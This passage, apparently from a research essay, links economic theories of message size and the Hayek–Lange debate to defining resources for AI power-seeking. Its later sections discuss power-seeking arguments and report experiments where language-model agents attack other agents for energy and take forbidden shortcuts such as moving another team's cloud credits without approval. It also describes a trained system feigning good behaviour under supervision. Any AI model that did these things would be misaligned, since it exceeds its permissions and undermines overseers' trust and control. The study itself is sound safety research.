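An analyst who knows that two agents trade in a convex exchange economy, and that the smallest sufficient message has dimension 4, can conclude that there are three goods without being told what they are. If she had assumed three agents instead, a dimension of 4 would imply two and a third goods, so she would know that at least one of her assumptions was wrong.

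This approach also handles flag colours better than counting bundles did. If flags come in three colours and people may have different tastes in colour, there are five goods and the smallest message for two agents has dimension 8. If everyone is known to be indifferent to colour, the dimension stays at 4 even if the analyst records each flag's colour. Counting bundles moved paint ahead of energy as soon as the analyst recorded the colours.

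### Which goods, and whose preferences?

The analyst can't tell from the dimension which things the three goods are. Mount and Reiter prove that if we relabel the messages continuously, the new messages work just as well, so the dimension doesn't favour one set of labels over another. Ann and Ben could quote a price for a hamper containing one chair and one unit of heat (3, at their prices) instead of a price for chairs, and the message would still have four numbers. Those numbers also don't correspond one to one with the goods, since two are prices and two are trades. So even where the count is right, the definition doesn't identify energy, timber or anything else that an agent might try to take.

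With a finite table of situations, she could learn less. Mount and Reiter extend their measure of size to finite sets, where it is the number of messages, but she couldn't infer from that number alone how many quantities the messages represent. If the agents needed 81 messages, these might represent four quantities with three levels each or two quantities with nine levels each.

She also has to know which problem the agents are solving. Jordan describes a mechanism that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities while leaving nobody worse off, and shows that it needs $nl$ numbers instead of $n(l-1)$. Ann and Ben would need six numbers, and if she assumed the formula was $n(l-1)$, she would infer four goods instead of three. In Marschak's model of a firm, managers use $L$ resources, and an allocator divides these among them to maximize total profit. With $n$ people including the allocator,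 the smallest message has dimension $nL$, because profit is already the unit of account, so the message has to include all $L$ prices. In this model, a dimension of 4 with two people would mean two resources.

The most serious difficulty is that the count depends on what people want. Suppose everyone is known to regard one chair as a perfect substitute for two units of heat. The exchange rate between chairs and heat is then fixed in advance, so Ann and Ben need to announce only one price and one trade. The dimension falls from 4 to 2 and the formula gives two goods, although they own the same things as before. The theorems are about Hurwicz's kind of environment, which includes preferences, and the proof varies those preferences while holding the stocks fixed. So a definition that relies on message dimension can't be stated in terms of states, actions and transitions alone.

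It also gives the wrong answer in the case that matters most to people worried about resource acquisition. Suppose energy is the only good and everyone always wants more of it. Any division of the energy is efficient as long as nobody wastes any, so the agents need no message to reach an efficient allocation. The formula correctly gives one good, but the message has no coordinates, so by this definition there are no resources. This happens because the smallest message contains what agents need to exchange one good for another, and agents who all want the same single good have nothing to exchange. A lone agent needs no messages either, however many things it could use.

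### When messages have to be long

Market messages are short partly because one person's consumption doesn't affect anyone else. Mount and Reiter mention an example of Hurwicz's in which it does, so the messages must either have a higher dimension or use a code like the Peano curve. Hurwicz also designed the "greed process", which reaches efficient allocations even without convexity, as long as agents don't affect one another directly. Its messages are whole sets of bundles that agents would prefer, so it works in more economies than the market does but needs far more information.

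Marschak lists a 1977 result by Xavier Calsamiglia that some economies with increasing returns in production need a message of infinite dimension. But *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms* describes a general class of non-convex economies in which a finite message is enough, provided that firms set prices equal to marginal cost and someone makes suitable transfers of income.

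Planning over time also lengthens the message. *A necessary condition for decentralization and an application to intertemporal allocation* (Hurwicz and Weinberger, 1990) shows that agents must check at least $T/2$ independent conditions to verify an investment plan for $T$ periods. For a plan with no final period, no finite message is enough.

In another of Calsamiglia's models, two agents share a single divisible good, and finding the exact optimum requires a message of infinitely many numbers. But Nisan and Segal found a procedure that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ bits. A theorem about exact efficiency can therefore overstate how much agents need to communicate in practice.

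The best division is harder to approximate when items are indivisible. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) considers two agents who divide $L$ indivisible items, where an item's value to an agent may depend on what else that agent has. Any procedure that finds the best division must reveal a price for each of the $2^L - 1$ non-empty bundles. For 20 items, that is 1,048,575 prices.

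An example with two items shows why. Suppose Ann values a chair at 2, a flag at 3 and the pair at 4, while Ben values the chair at 1, the flag at 2 and the pair at 4. All four ways of dividing the items are worth 4 in total. To prove that one division is best, we need prices at which neither agent would prefer a different division, and Ann's price for her bundle plus Ben's price for his must come to the same total in every division. If Ann's price for a bundle were lower than her valuation, she would ask for that bundle. If it were higher, Ben's price for the remaining items would be correspondingly lower, and he would ask for those. Ann's three prices must therefore equal her three valuations. Other valuations would need other prices, so the message must contain three independent numbers, one for each bundle.

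If the value of each item never depended on the others, Ann could announce 20 numbers and Ben could then choose the best division. The items are the same in both cases, so the increase from 20 numbers to more than a million comes entirely from what the agents might want. An analyst who didn't know that the items were indivisible and applied the formula for exchange economies would conclude that there were 524,288.5 goods instead of 20.

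Accepting a worse division doesn't reduce the communication much. Segal reports that guaranteeing any improvement over giving everything to one agent still requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. If 20 things in an unfamiliar environment were useful mainly in combination, the smallest message would be a very long list of prices, most of them for combinations that no agent ends up with.

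### Prices as sets of alternatives

Ordinary prices apply only when agents are buying something. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, generalizes them to any problem in which a group has to choose among alternatives. Instead of prices, the message gives each agent a *budget set* of alternatives, and an agent accepts the message if it prefers nothing in its set to the proposed alternative. Segal proves that, for a large class of problems, a message can verify the choice only if it reveals such budget sets. These problems include finding an allocation that is efficient, one that is efficient to within a given error, and one in which nobody envies anybody else.

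His survey applies this to jobs. A matching of workers to firms is *stable* if no firm and group of workers would all prefer to leave their current matches and work together. The message used to verify stability gives each worker a list of firms and each firm a list of workers. For every worker and firm not matched to each other, either the firm is on the worker's list or the worker is on the firm's list. A worker accepts if she prefers her current job to every firm on her list. A firm accepts if it couldn't improve its staff by hiring from its list, with or without dismissing anyone. If they all accept, at least one side has turned down each possible new pairing, so the matching is stable.

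These lists are short. With 5 firms and 20 workers, about 150 bits are enough to describe the matching and all the lists. If a firm had to rank every possible group of workers, its ranking alone could take almost 20 million bits.

A budget set is a kind of option set, but its alternatives depend on what everyone else wants as well as on the structure of the environment. A worker's budget set needn't include a firm that prefers its present staff to her, although nothing physically prevents her from working there. If the staff changed their minds about their jobs, her budget set might have to change too.

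The theorem doesn't apply to every goal. If the object had to go to whoever values it less, no price could verify that Ben should get it. Both agents would still accept the same price if Ben came to value the object more than Ann does, but it should then go to Ann. Prices also can't verify a payment meant to make two people equally well off, because the payment should rise with the winner's valuation, but the winner would still accept the old one. Segal suggests that prices can verify only goals that are in some way aligned with what individuals want.

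Quoting prices is not always a good way to find an allocation, either. Nisan and Segal constructed a problem with indivisible items in which agents can reach an efficient allocation by exchanging a number of bits proportional to the number of items. If the agents could only answer questions of the form "what would you buy at these prices?", they would need exponentially many questions.

These results assume that agents answer honestly. Segal describes work with Ronald Fadel on how much more agents must communicate when they answer in their own interest. Suppose an expert knows how to achieve many goals, and a manager privately knows which goal matters. If both are honest, the manager names the goal and the expert explains how to achieve it. But if the expert has her own preferences, she could slant her advice once she knows the goal. To keep her honest, the manager has to hear almost everything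 she knows before naming the goal, which can take exponentially longer.

Even honest agents may not need prices if they can accept a small risk of a poor result. In another of Segal's examples, two people choose among a very large number of alternatives, and each likes only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose there are a trillion alternatives and each person likes any given one with a probability of one in a billion, independently. Each will probably like about a thousand, but the chance that any alternative pleases both is only about one in a million. If one person names an alternative she likes, the result is almost certainly efficient, and naming it takes 40 bits. Proving the result efficient would require revealing prices that rule out every alternative both might have liked, which would take more than 1,400 bits. Segal suggests that this may explain why firms often rely on a manager's orders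 instead of an internal market.

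## The Hayek–Lange debate as a test of prices

Hurwicz's question about messages grew out of the socialist calculation debate, which began as an argument about whether a government that owned every mine, forest and factory could use them sensibly. To answer that, both sides had to explain how anyone can tell how much an input matters, and what they must know beforehand. Anyone who wants to define resources by their prices faces the same two questions.

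### Calculation without a market

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagines a state that owns all the means of production and gives people coupons for consumer goods. People can still trade what they receive. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the state has to hand them out at that ratio, or it will treat people who get only cigarettes unfairly. Consumer goods therefore have prices, and people may even use money. But nobody buys or sells machines or mines, so they have no prices.

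Mises thought that planners could often decide what they wanted without prices. They can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and decide whether they prefer the wine or 500 hectolitres of oil. Choosing how to produce what they want is harder. A farmer living alone can compare more pasture with more hunting without prices, but a government that wants more energy might have to choose between a hydroelectric plant and a larger coal mine, both of which use many intermediate products over many years. In a market, prices give these products a common unit and reflect how much everyone else wants them. A producer who can't make a profit learns that others have better uses for her inputs. Mises concluded that rational production is impossible without such prices.

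Ludwig von Mises admitted that prices leave out whatever nobody trades, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. He didn't think this mattered much, because people value a waterfall directly and can take it into account without calculating.

"Impossible" is too strong as a claim about logic. Kantorovich's method gives every input a shadow price even if nobody trades anything. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had made a related point in 1908, before Mises wrote, by setting out the equations a ministry of production would have to solve. In such a system, each good has an unknown price and an equation requiring its supply to match demand. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, Barone thought no ministry could solve the equations in practice.

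The numbers support him. In a foreword to the same edition, Yuri Maltsev writes that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. He also repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a fully checked plan for the following year.

Barone's approach also requires somebody to list the goods before writing the first equation, because there is an equation for each good.

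### Lange's board

As the Polish economist Oskar Lange later described their position, Friedrich Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody could solve thousands of simultaneous equations in practice. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that nobody needed to. In his scheme, people buy consumer goods in an ordinary market, and the state owns the enterprises. Managers must produce as cheaply as they can and choose output so that marginal cost equals price. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs, and it can start with any prices. It then raises the price of an input when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus.

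We can write the rule for one input as

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,\big[D(p_t) - S\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $D(p_t)$ is the total amount that managers order at that price, $S$ is the supply, and $k$ determines how strongly the board reacts.

Suppose the board has 90 units of timber for a chair factory and a crate factory. At a price of $p$, the chair factory's manager orders $100 - 10p$ units and the crate factory's manager orders $90 - 10p$. The board starts with a price of 3 and raises it by 1 for every 40 units of shortage.

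| Round | Price | Chair factory orders | Crate factory orders | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5 |

Each round halves the gap between the price and 5. At a price of 5, the factories order 50 and 40 units, which uses up the supply. The last unit of timber is then worth 5 to each factory, so moving timber between them would gain nothing. The board found this allocation by adding up orders, without learning what either factory does with its timber.

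But it would have failed if it had raised the price by 1 for every 8 units of shortage. The price would have jumped from 3 to 8, then fallen to 0.5, and the swings would have kept growing. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange acknowledged that his original essay had assumed the process would converge. He added that prices in real markets can also fluctuate for a long time or never settle.

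Lange thanked Mises for making socialists take the problem seriously, and proposed putting up a statue of him in the hall of the planning board. According to *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), Mises thought socialists had conceded defeat with proposals like Lange's, because they had once promised to abolish markets, prices and competition and now wanted to bring competition back.

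### Where does the list of goods come from?

In his best-known contribution, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek grants that if someone knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a problem of pure logic. But he argues that nobody has all these facts, because they are spread among millions of people. Many are facts about a particular place and time rather than scientific facts that experts could look up. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which ships would otherwise sail half empty and filling them. Someone else may know of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could replace a failed delivery.

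Such facts are often about what can replace what. Hayek points out that even a large, highly mechanized plant depends on its surroundings for roof tiles, stationery and many other things it can't provide for itself. It keeps running partly because another supplier steps in when one fails to deliver.

A central authority would have to work from statistics, which Hayek thinks can't include facts of this kind. Statisticians have to ignore small differences and lump together, "as resources of one kind", things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may be very important for a particular decision.

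Lange's board only partly avoids this objection. It doesn't collect local knowledge, because each manager uses her own when she decides how much to order. In Hurwicz's terms, the procedure preserves privacy, as a market does. But the managers can only order what is on the board's list.

Suppose a third of the 90 units of timber is dry and the rest is green, meaning freshly cut and still wet. The chair factory can use only dry timber, while the crate factory can use either. The board lists both kinds as "timber", and its depots send everyone a random mixture. The manager of the chair factory now has to order three units for every one she can use. At the opening price of 3, she orders 30 units, and the crate factory orders 60 as before. Orders match supply in the first round, so the board doesn't change the price.

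Yet the chair factory has only 10 units of dry timber, and 20 units of green timber lie unused in its yard. The crate factory has 20 units of dry timber and would lose nothing by trading them for the green timber, while the chair factory would have three times as much usable timber. The total value of the timber, counting each unit at its worth to the factory that uses it, would rise from 455 to 615. The board's list, however, doesn't distinguish dry timber from green, so it wouldn't show any gain from the trade.

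If the board listed dry and green timber separately, supply would match demand at a price of 7 for dry and 3 for green. Lange's rule would move the board towards those prices once it had separated the two kinds. But the rule wouldn't lead the board to separate them, because there was no shortage or surplus of "timber" as a whole.

A market doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the difference either, but people who do can make money from it. A merchant who can recognize dry timber could buy three mixed units for 9, then sell the dry one for 7 and the green ones for 3 each, making a profit of 4. Hayek's shippers and arbitrageurs earn their living in a similar way, by noticing that things which look the same to others, such as the same commodity in two towns, are worth different amounts.

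### What could the board learn?

A defender of Lange can reply that the manager of the chair factory knows why she has a yard full of green timber and could tell the board, which could then add a line to its list. Lange's procedure does not require the list to stay the same. This seems to be a good answer for dry and green timber.

It works less well as the number of distinctions grows. If timber differs in ten yes-or-no ways, there are 1,024 kinds. Most of these differences won't matter to anyone, so the board has to find out which ones deserve a separate price. The answer changes as green timber dries, and it may change again when a new customer cares about the grain. Nobody knows about some differences until someone happens to use the material in a new way. The crate factory might discover that green boards split less often when its workers nail them. Hayek therefore asks for "a process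 by which knowledge is constantly communicated and acquired", and criticizes economists who start from the assumption that people already know the facts.

The board would also need honest reports. Kochanowicz summarizes Hayek's 1940 objection that the board would need an army of controllers to check managers' calculations, and that they would have to compare each manager's choice with all the alternatives. It isn't clear what would motivate managers to find the cheapest method, or stop them from cheating. The manager of the chair factory gains from reporting the difference between dry and green timber, but the manager of the crate factory has no reason to mention that he could do without the dry timber.

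So a planner could learn much of what Hayek thought only local people knew. But the defender's reply also concedes that the board gets the list from people who already know what they want to make and what they can make it from, rather than working it out from the forest or from the prices it has set.

### Reading resources off a description

If our analyst's table of situations and moves is complete, nobody has to tell her about dry and green timber. She could follow the moves to see which situations lead to chairs, and so work out every possible substitution. Hayek's argument about local knowledge would then cast doubt on whether anyone could give her such a table, but not on whether she could use it this way.

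In practice, whoever compiles the description will merge things that seem alike. An inventory of a company's computer network might list forty servers as interchangeable, although one of them has the only copy of a password. An analyst working from this inventory would miss the server that an intruder would most want to control. This problem affects every definition discussed so far, including those that count options, because none can recover a distinction that the description leaves out.

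Hayek's second argument applies even if the table is complete. He imagines a single mind with all the data about a small economy. To avoid reconsidering everything whenever something changes, this mind would have to attach a number to each scarce input. The number depends on how the input fits into the whole structure of means and ends, and Hayek writes that it "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing".

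The workshop's shadow prices support this. The same unit of energy was worth 3 to an owner with ten units and nothing to an otherwise similar owner with a hundred. The analyst's table lists the means and their quantities, but not the ends.

Hayek and the economist Joseph Schumpeter disagreed on the same point. Schumpeter had argued that rational calculation doesn't require markets for means of production, because consumers who value consumer goods thereby also value whatever goes into making them. Hayek objected that the value of an input also depends on how much of it is available, and that Schumpeter's conclusion follows only for someone who knows all these facts at once. Duality theory partly supports both of them. Shadow prices follow from the values of the products, the recipes and the stocks, but only someone who knows all three can derive them, and the analyst doesn't know the values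 of the products.

In *Nature and History of the Problem*, his introduction to a 1935 collection of essays, Hayek had already distinguished economic problems from technological ones. A problem is technological if it has a single fixed purpose, such as getting as much metal as possible from a quantity of ore, or building a bridge quickly with a given number of men. By this standard, an AI with one final goal faces a technological problem, however large its economy. An observer would need to know that goal to state the problem, and could then in principle solve it and find the AI's shadow prices.

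### What a price leaves out

Hayek's best-known example is about tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a source of it disappears. Users of tin only need to know that it has become scarcer, not why, and a higher price is enough to make them use less. Hayek compares the price system to a telecommunications network, and its users to an engineer who watches a few dials.

The example shows how much prices can do, but tin users also contribute a lot of knowledge. Each already knows how much tin she uses, what she could use instead, and how much her customers would mind. The price is enough only when combined with these facts, which is also why the market messages Hurwicz studied can be so short.

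Suppose all the timber is dry again and its price rises from 5 to 6. The chair factory will reduce its order from 50 units to 40, and the crate factory from 40 to 30. A fire that destroyed 20 units would have this effect, and so would a new boatyard that wants 20 units at the new price. The managers should respond the same way to either, and Hayek considers it very significant that they needn't know the cause. But an observer who hopes to learn about the world from the price does need to know it, because the fire reduces the amount of timber, while the boatyard leaves that amount unchanged and adds an agent who wants it.

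Current prices are also a poor guide to which inputs will matter later. Lange writes that present prices reflect present conditions, which investment then changes. In his example, the television industry created the demand for television sets rather than responding to it. He therefore thought that long-term plans should use future shadow prices, which planners would calculate after choosing an objective, such as maximizing the increase in national income. Planners with a different objective would get different prices, so even this method of forecasting which inputs will be scarce requires a goal.

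### Why prices can't reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) show in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if information is costly, prices can never reflect everything that anyone knows, even in a good market.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon,$$

where traders can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, and nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. Traders who have paid buy more of the asset when $\theta$ is high, which raises its price. Other traders can therefore learn something about $\theta$ from the price without paying.

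If nothing else affected the price, the other traders could work out $\theta$ exactly from it, so those who had paid would have no advantage and would stop paying. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information about $\theta$, and as long as the cost wasn't too high, someone could gain by paying. Neither case is an equilibrium. To get one, Grossman and Stiglitz let the supply of the asset vary randomly, so traders who see a high price can't tell whether $\theta$ is high or supply is low.

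When some traders pay and others don't, the equilibrium satisfies

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and $\theta$, $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk, and $n$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by the variance of $\varepsilon$. If $n = 1$ and $ac = 0.05$, then $\rho^2$ is about 0.89. Doubling the cost of information reduces $\rho^2$ to about 0.78. The price becomes more informative as information gets cheaper, but the right-hand side is positive whenever information has a cost.

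The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. If supply becomes more erratic, the price at first reveals less, so more traders find it worthwhile to pay for information, and in the model their trading makes the price exactly as informative as it was before.

The timber merchant is in a similar position. If the price of every stack already showed how dry the timber was, she would gain nothing by spending an afternoon inspecting it. Merchants have a reason to inspect timber only if they can profit from knowing more than the price reveals, so an observer who reads only prices will always miss some of what the participants know.

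This is a problem for Hayek's side as well as for the observer, because it limits how well markets can spread knowledge. Lange's board could avoid it by paying inspectors a wage and publishing what they find, since the inspectors wouldn't need to profit from trading. The board would still have to decide which stacks were worth inspecting and what to look for. The model doesn't address that decision, because its traders know from the start which assets exist and which fact about them is worth buying.

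### Faster computers

By 1967, Lange thought computers had settled his argument with Hayek and Robbins. He wrote that if he were to rewrite his essay, he would ask them "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device whose trial and error also causes gains and losses for people.

Lange did see some advantages in markets. He thought some economic problems were too complex for any computer, or would require one that cost too much. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, and he saw no point in replacing them. Planners would also have to check their computed forecasts against what the market actually did. This last point partly supports Hayek, because it means the equations may contain errors that planners can find only by using them.

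Lange's answer rebuts the argument he attributes to Hayek and Robbins. A computer 30,000 times as fast as the ones in Fedorenko's joke would finish the plan in a year. But Hayek's 1945 argument is about where the equations come from. In the mixed timber example, the equations were easy and the board solved them correctly in one round. A faster computer would have reached the same price of 3, and the green timber would still have been in the wrong yard.

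### AI planners

Modern AI might help gather the facts that go into the equations, as well as solve them faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this is a reason to reappraise Hayek. They expect AI to turn local knowledge into data that people can copy and send elsewhere, and to let a single decision-maker process far more of it. In their example, a shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive about a half-empty truck or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's head office can now learn this from detailed sales data.

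Their model asks who should own the assets of an organization that consists of a headquarters and several local managers. If managers can't pass on their local knowledge, it is best for them to own the assets that this knowledge makes useful, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort. This part of the model agrees with Hayek. If the knowledge can move, headquarters can coordinate the assets itself. With $N$ similar managers, central ownership is better whenever

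$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, $K$ is the number of assets headquarters can process, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. Suppose there are ten managers and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If headquarters can process five assets, coordination has to multiply the value of extra effort by about 2.5 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, a factor of about 1.25 is enough.

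Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a headquarters expert system to tell stores when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention writers who see such companies as evidence that socialist planning could work.

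Mises anticipated this kind of evidence when he wrote that state-owned firms in a market economy can calculate because they are surrounded by private firms and market prices. Walmart likewise buys from suppliers at prices negotiated in a market, and its sales data record what customers bought at particular prices. Its success counts against Hayek because it shows that a head office can learn a great deal about distant stores, but it is much weaker evidence that an economy could do without markets.

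Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI could just as well decentralize decisions. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already in the franchise manual. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant demand forecasts that only large companies used to have, and she might then leave the franchise. Goldfarb also expects AI to become widely available, and he questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of organizations.

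Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards too, but expect centralization to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. They also accept that centralization has limits. Machines may have too little data about rare situations and unusual tastes. Signals take time to travel. A message from Earth takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions for itself. People may also want humans to keep making certain decisions, and the law may require it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

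The disagreement is mostly about who will end up with the knowledge, and it doesn't change the list of goods. The model of headquarters and managers starts from a given set of assets, much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from a given set of resources. Local knowledge is what a manager already knows and may or may not be able to pass on. An AI that received everything the managers knew would still lack the facts none of them had discovered.

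However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe AI systems that find patterns no person could list, for example in fraud detection. This comes closer to answering Hayek. A planning system with moisture sensors in every yard might detect that the chair factory wastes only wet timber, and split "timber" into two goods without being asked. It could also run trials, such as nailing green boards to see whether they split. The new information would come from the sensors and trials, and more computing power would mainly help the system use it. How much of Hayek's local knowledge such a system could replace is an empirical question, and the answer may change quickly.

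Even a planner that was very good at this would have to choose what to measure and what to try. One that had to make chairs would soon learn about moisture and strength, while one that had to heat houses would learn how long each kind of wood burns. After a year in the same forest, the two planners would probably have different lists of goods, and both lists could be correct.

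## Checking predicted resources against what AI systems do

An analyst can test her list of resources, however she made it, by watching what AI agents try to acquire. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran experiments in which agents could take things nobody had told them to take. Before using the results, she has to work out what her list predicts, because a resource such as energy may be useful to most agents even if most of them don't try to acquire it.

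### From useful to pursued

Acquiring a resource takes time, and it may change the environment or provoke other agents, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving theorems. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she might not give up a large part of her life to get rich.

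Agents may also have other goals that count against taking what they could use, which is why Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

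Money would help most people with something, and most people pursue some of it. Thorstad, for example, wants to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. A definition of "resource" meant to predict which parts of a system agents will pursue needs only Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents tend to pursue things that are useful to them. An argument that AI threatens humanity's existence also needs the stronger claim that agents will do so to a catastrophic degree.

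Thorstad doesn't think the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish even that. The theorems are most directly about agents avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources, and Thorstad sees no quick way to argue from agents keeping their options open to agents taking everything. He also doubts that the threat would last, because designers might avoid it by offering agents something like Dreamland.

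He also objects to counting rearranged goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime comes out best in three-quarters of the possible rearrangements instead of half, but he is no more likely to commit one.

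### Replies to Thorstad

A tendency to seek power can matter even if not every AI system has it. The version of the argument that Thorstad quotes from Carlsmith requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over humans. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of seeking power, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Real systems wouldn't be independent, and a system that seeks power may not get it, but the example shows why someone could reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and still worry. Levinstein and Rushing take roughly this position. They think it unreasonable to be nearly certain either way, and put the probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

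Turner's later work with Tadepalli addresses a different objection, that real systems don't optimize. It assumes only that someone can redirect the systems. It doesn't address the point about the old lady, because they still count settings without estimating how likely each one is.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) comes closer by considering all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. It argues that many of them would still favour power-seeking in new situations, provided that the agent learns a goal at all. If so, careful training rules out many bad goals but can't distinguish between those that fit the training data equally well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that training might even favour the wrong ones. A system that wanted power could behave well while it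 expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would reinforce its goal of gaining power.

Thorstad expects capable systems to generalize better than this. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understands the objection, but weak evidence of how it will act as an agent.

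Both sides are arguing about which goals training produces, and neither could settle this from the environment's structure. Even if we know an agent will want something, we may not know what it will seize. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI that calculates digits of pi. It might protect an economy that can make and keep improving chips, rather than seize chip factories. In that case, an analyst who had correctly identified chips as a resource would still be wrong about which buildings to guard.

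### Experiments on language-model agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had eight language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and died if it ran out of energy. The prompt included these rules and the available actions, among them sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy. The agents collected energy even though the prompt set no goal.

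In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro each attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. The reported averages and standard deviations imply six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials and the two Gemini models in three each. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. With that sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial, Gemini-2.5-Flash in none, and Gemini-2.5-Pro still in three.

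Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. But the added sentence changed nothing about the grid or the energy, so the result is at least as good evidence that GPT-4o was responding to the framing of the story in the prompt. An analyst with only the table of states and moves would have had to make the same prediction for both conditions.

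The experimenters had also chosen the resource in advance. The prompt called it energy and explained that agents die without it, so the experiment tests whether models pursue energy, not whether it could have been identified from the structure of the environment. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder words for killing, but they didn't rename the energy. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gives even less evidence about unprompted behaviour, because the prompt in its 570 simulations with 11 models made survival by "maintaining your personal power" the agent's primary goal.

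*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one, a team is short of cloud-computing credits. The agent is supposed to scale down services and request an extension, but it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can submit a job to a GPU cluster through an account it isn't supposed to use.

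Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three tasks, including taking another team's credits, produced 73 of the cases. Four others, including the GPU task, produced only 13, so agents didn't equally pursue everything that might count as a resource.

Comparing the eight versions of each task can show what affected the agents' choices. The table gives four of these versions, with 210 runs each.

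| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted, useless | Works | 1 |

Emphasizing that the task was critical did not change the rate. Blocking the official procedure changed it the most, which fits a definition based on prices, since extra credits are worth far more to an agent when they are all it lacks than when it can finish without them. Even so, agents refrained in most of the blocked runs. In one pair of runs on the credits task, GLM-5.1 transferred the missing 500 credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

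Usefulness seems to matter here, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish convergence across final goals. They also built every shortcut themselves and wrote the program that detects it. They chose the resource in advance by making credits the only thing the agent lacked.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured whether agents take more than they need. Seven models administered an isolated Linux system across a total of 2,800 tasks. Azarm and colleagues compared the resources and permissions each agent acquired with the minimum the task required. Other language models checked the records for five kinds of power-seeking. One was resource acquisition, such as hoarding resources or collecting data the task didn't require.

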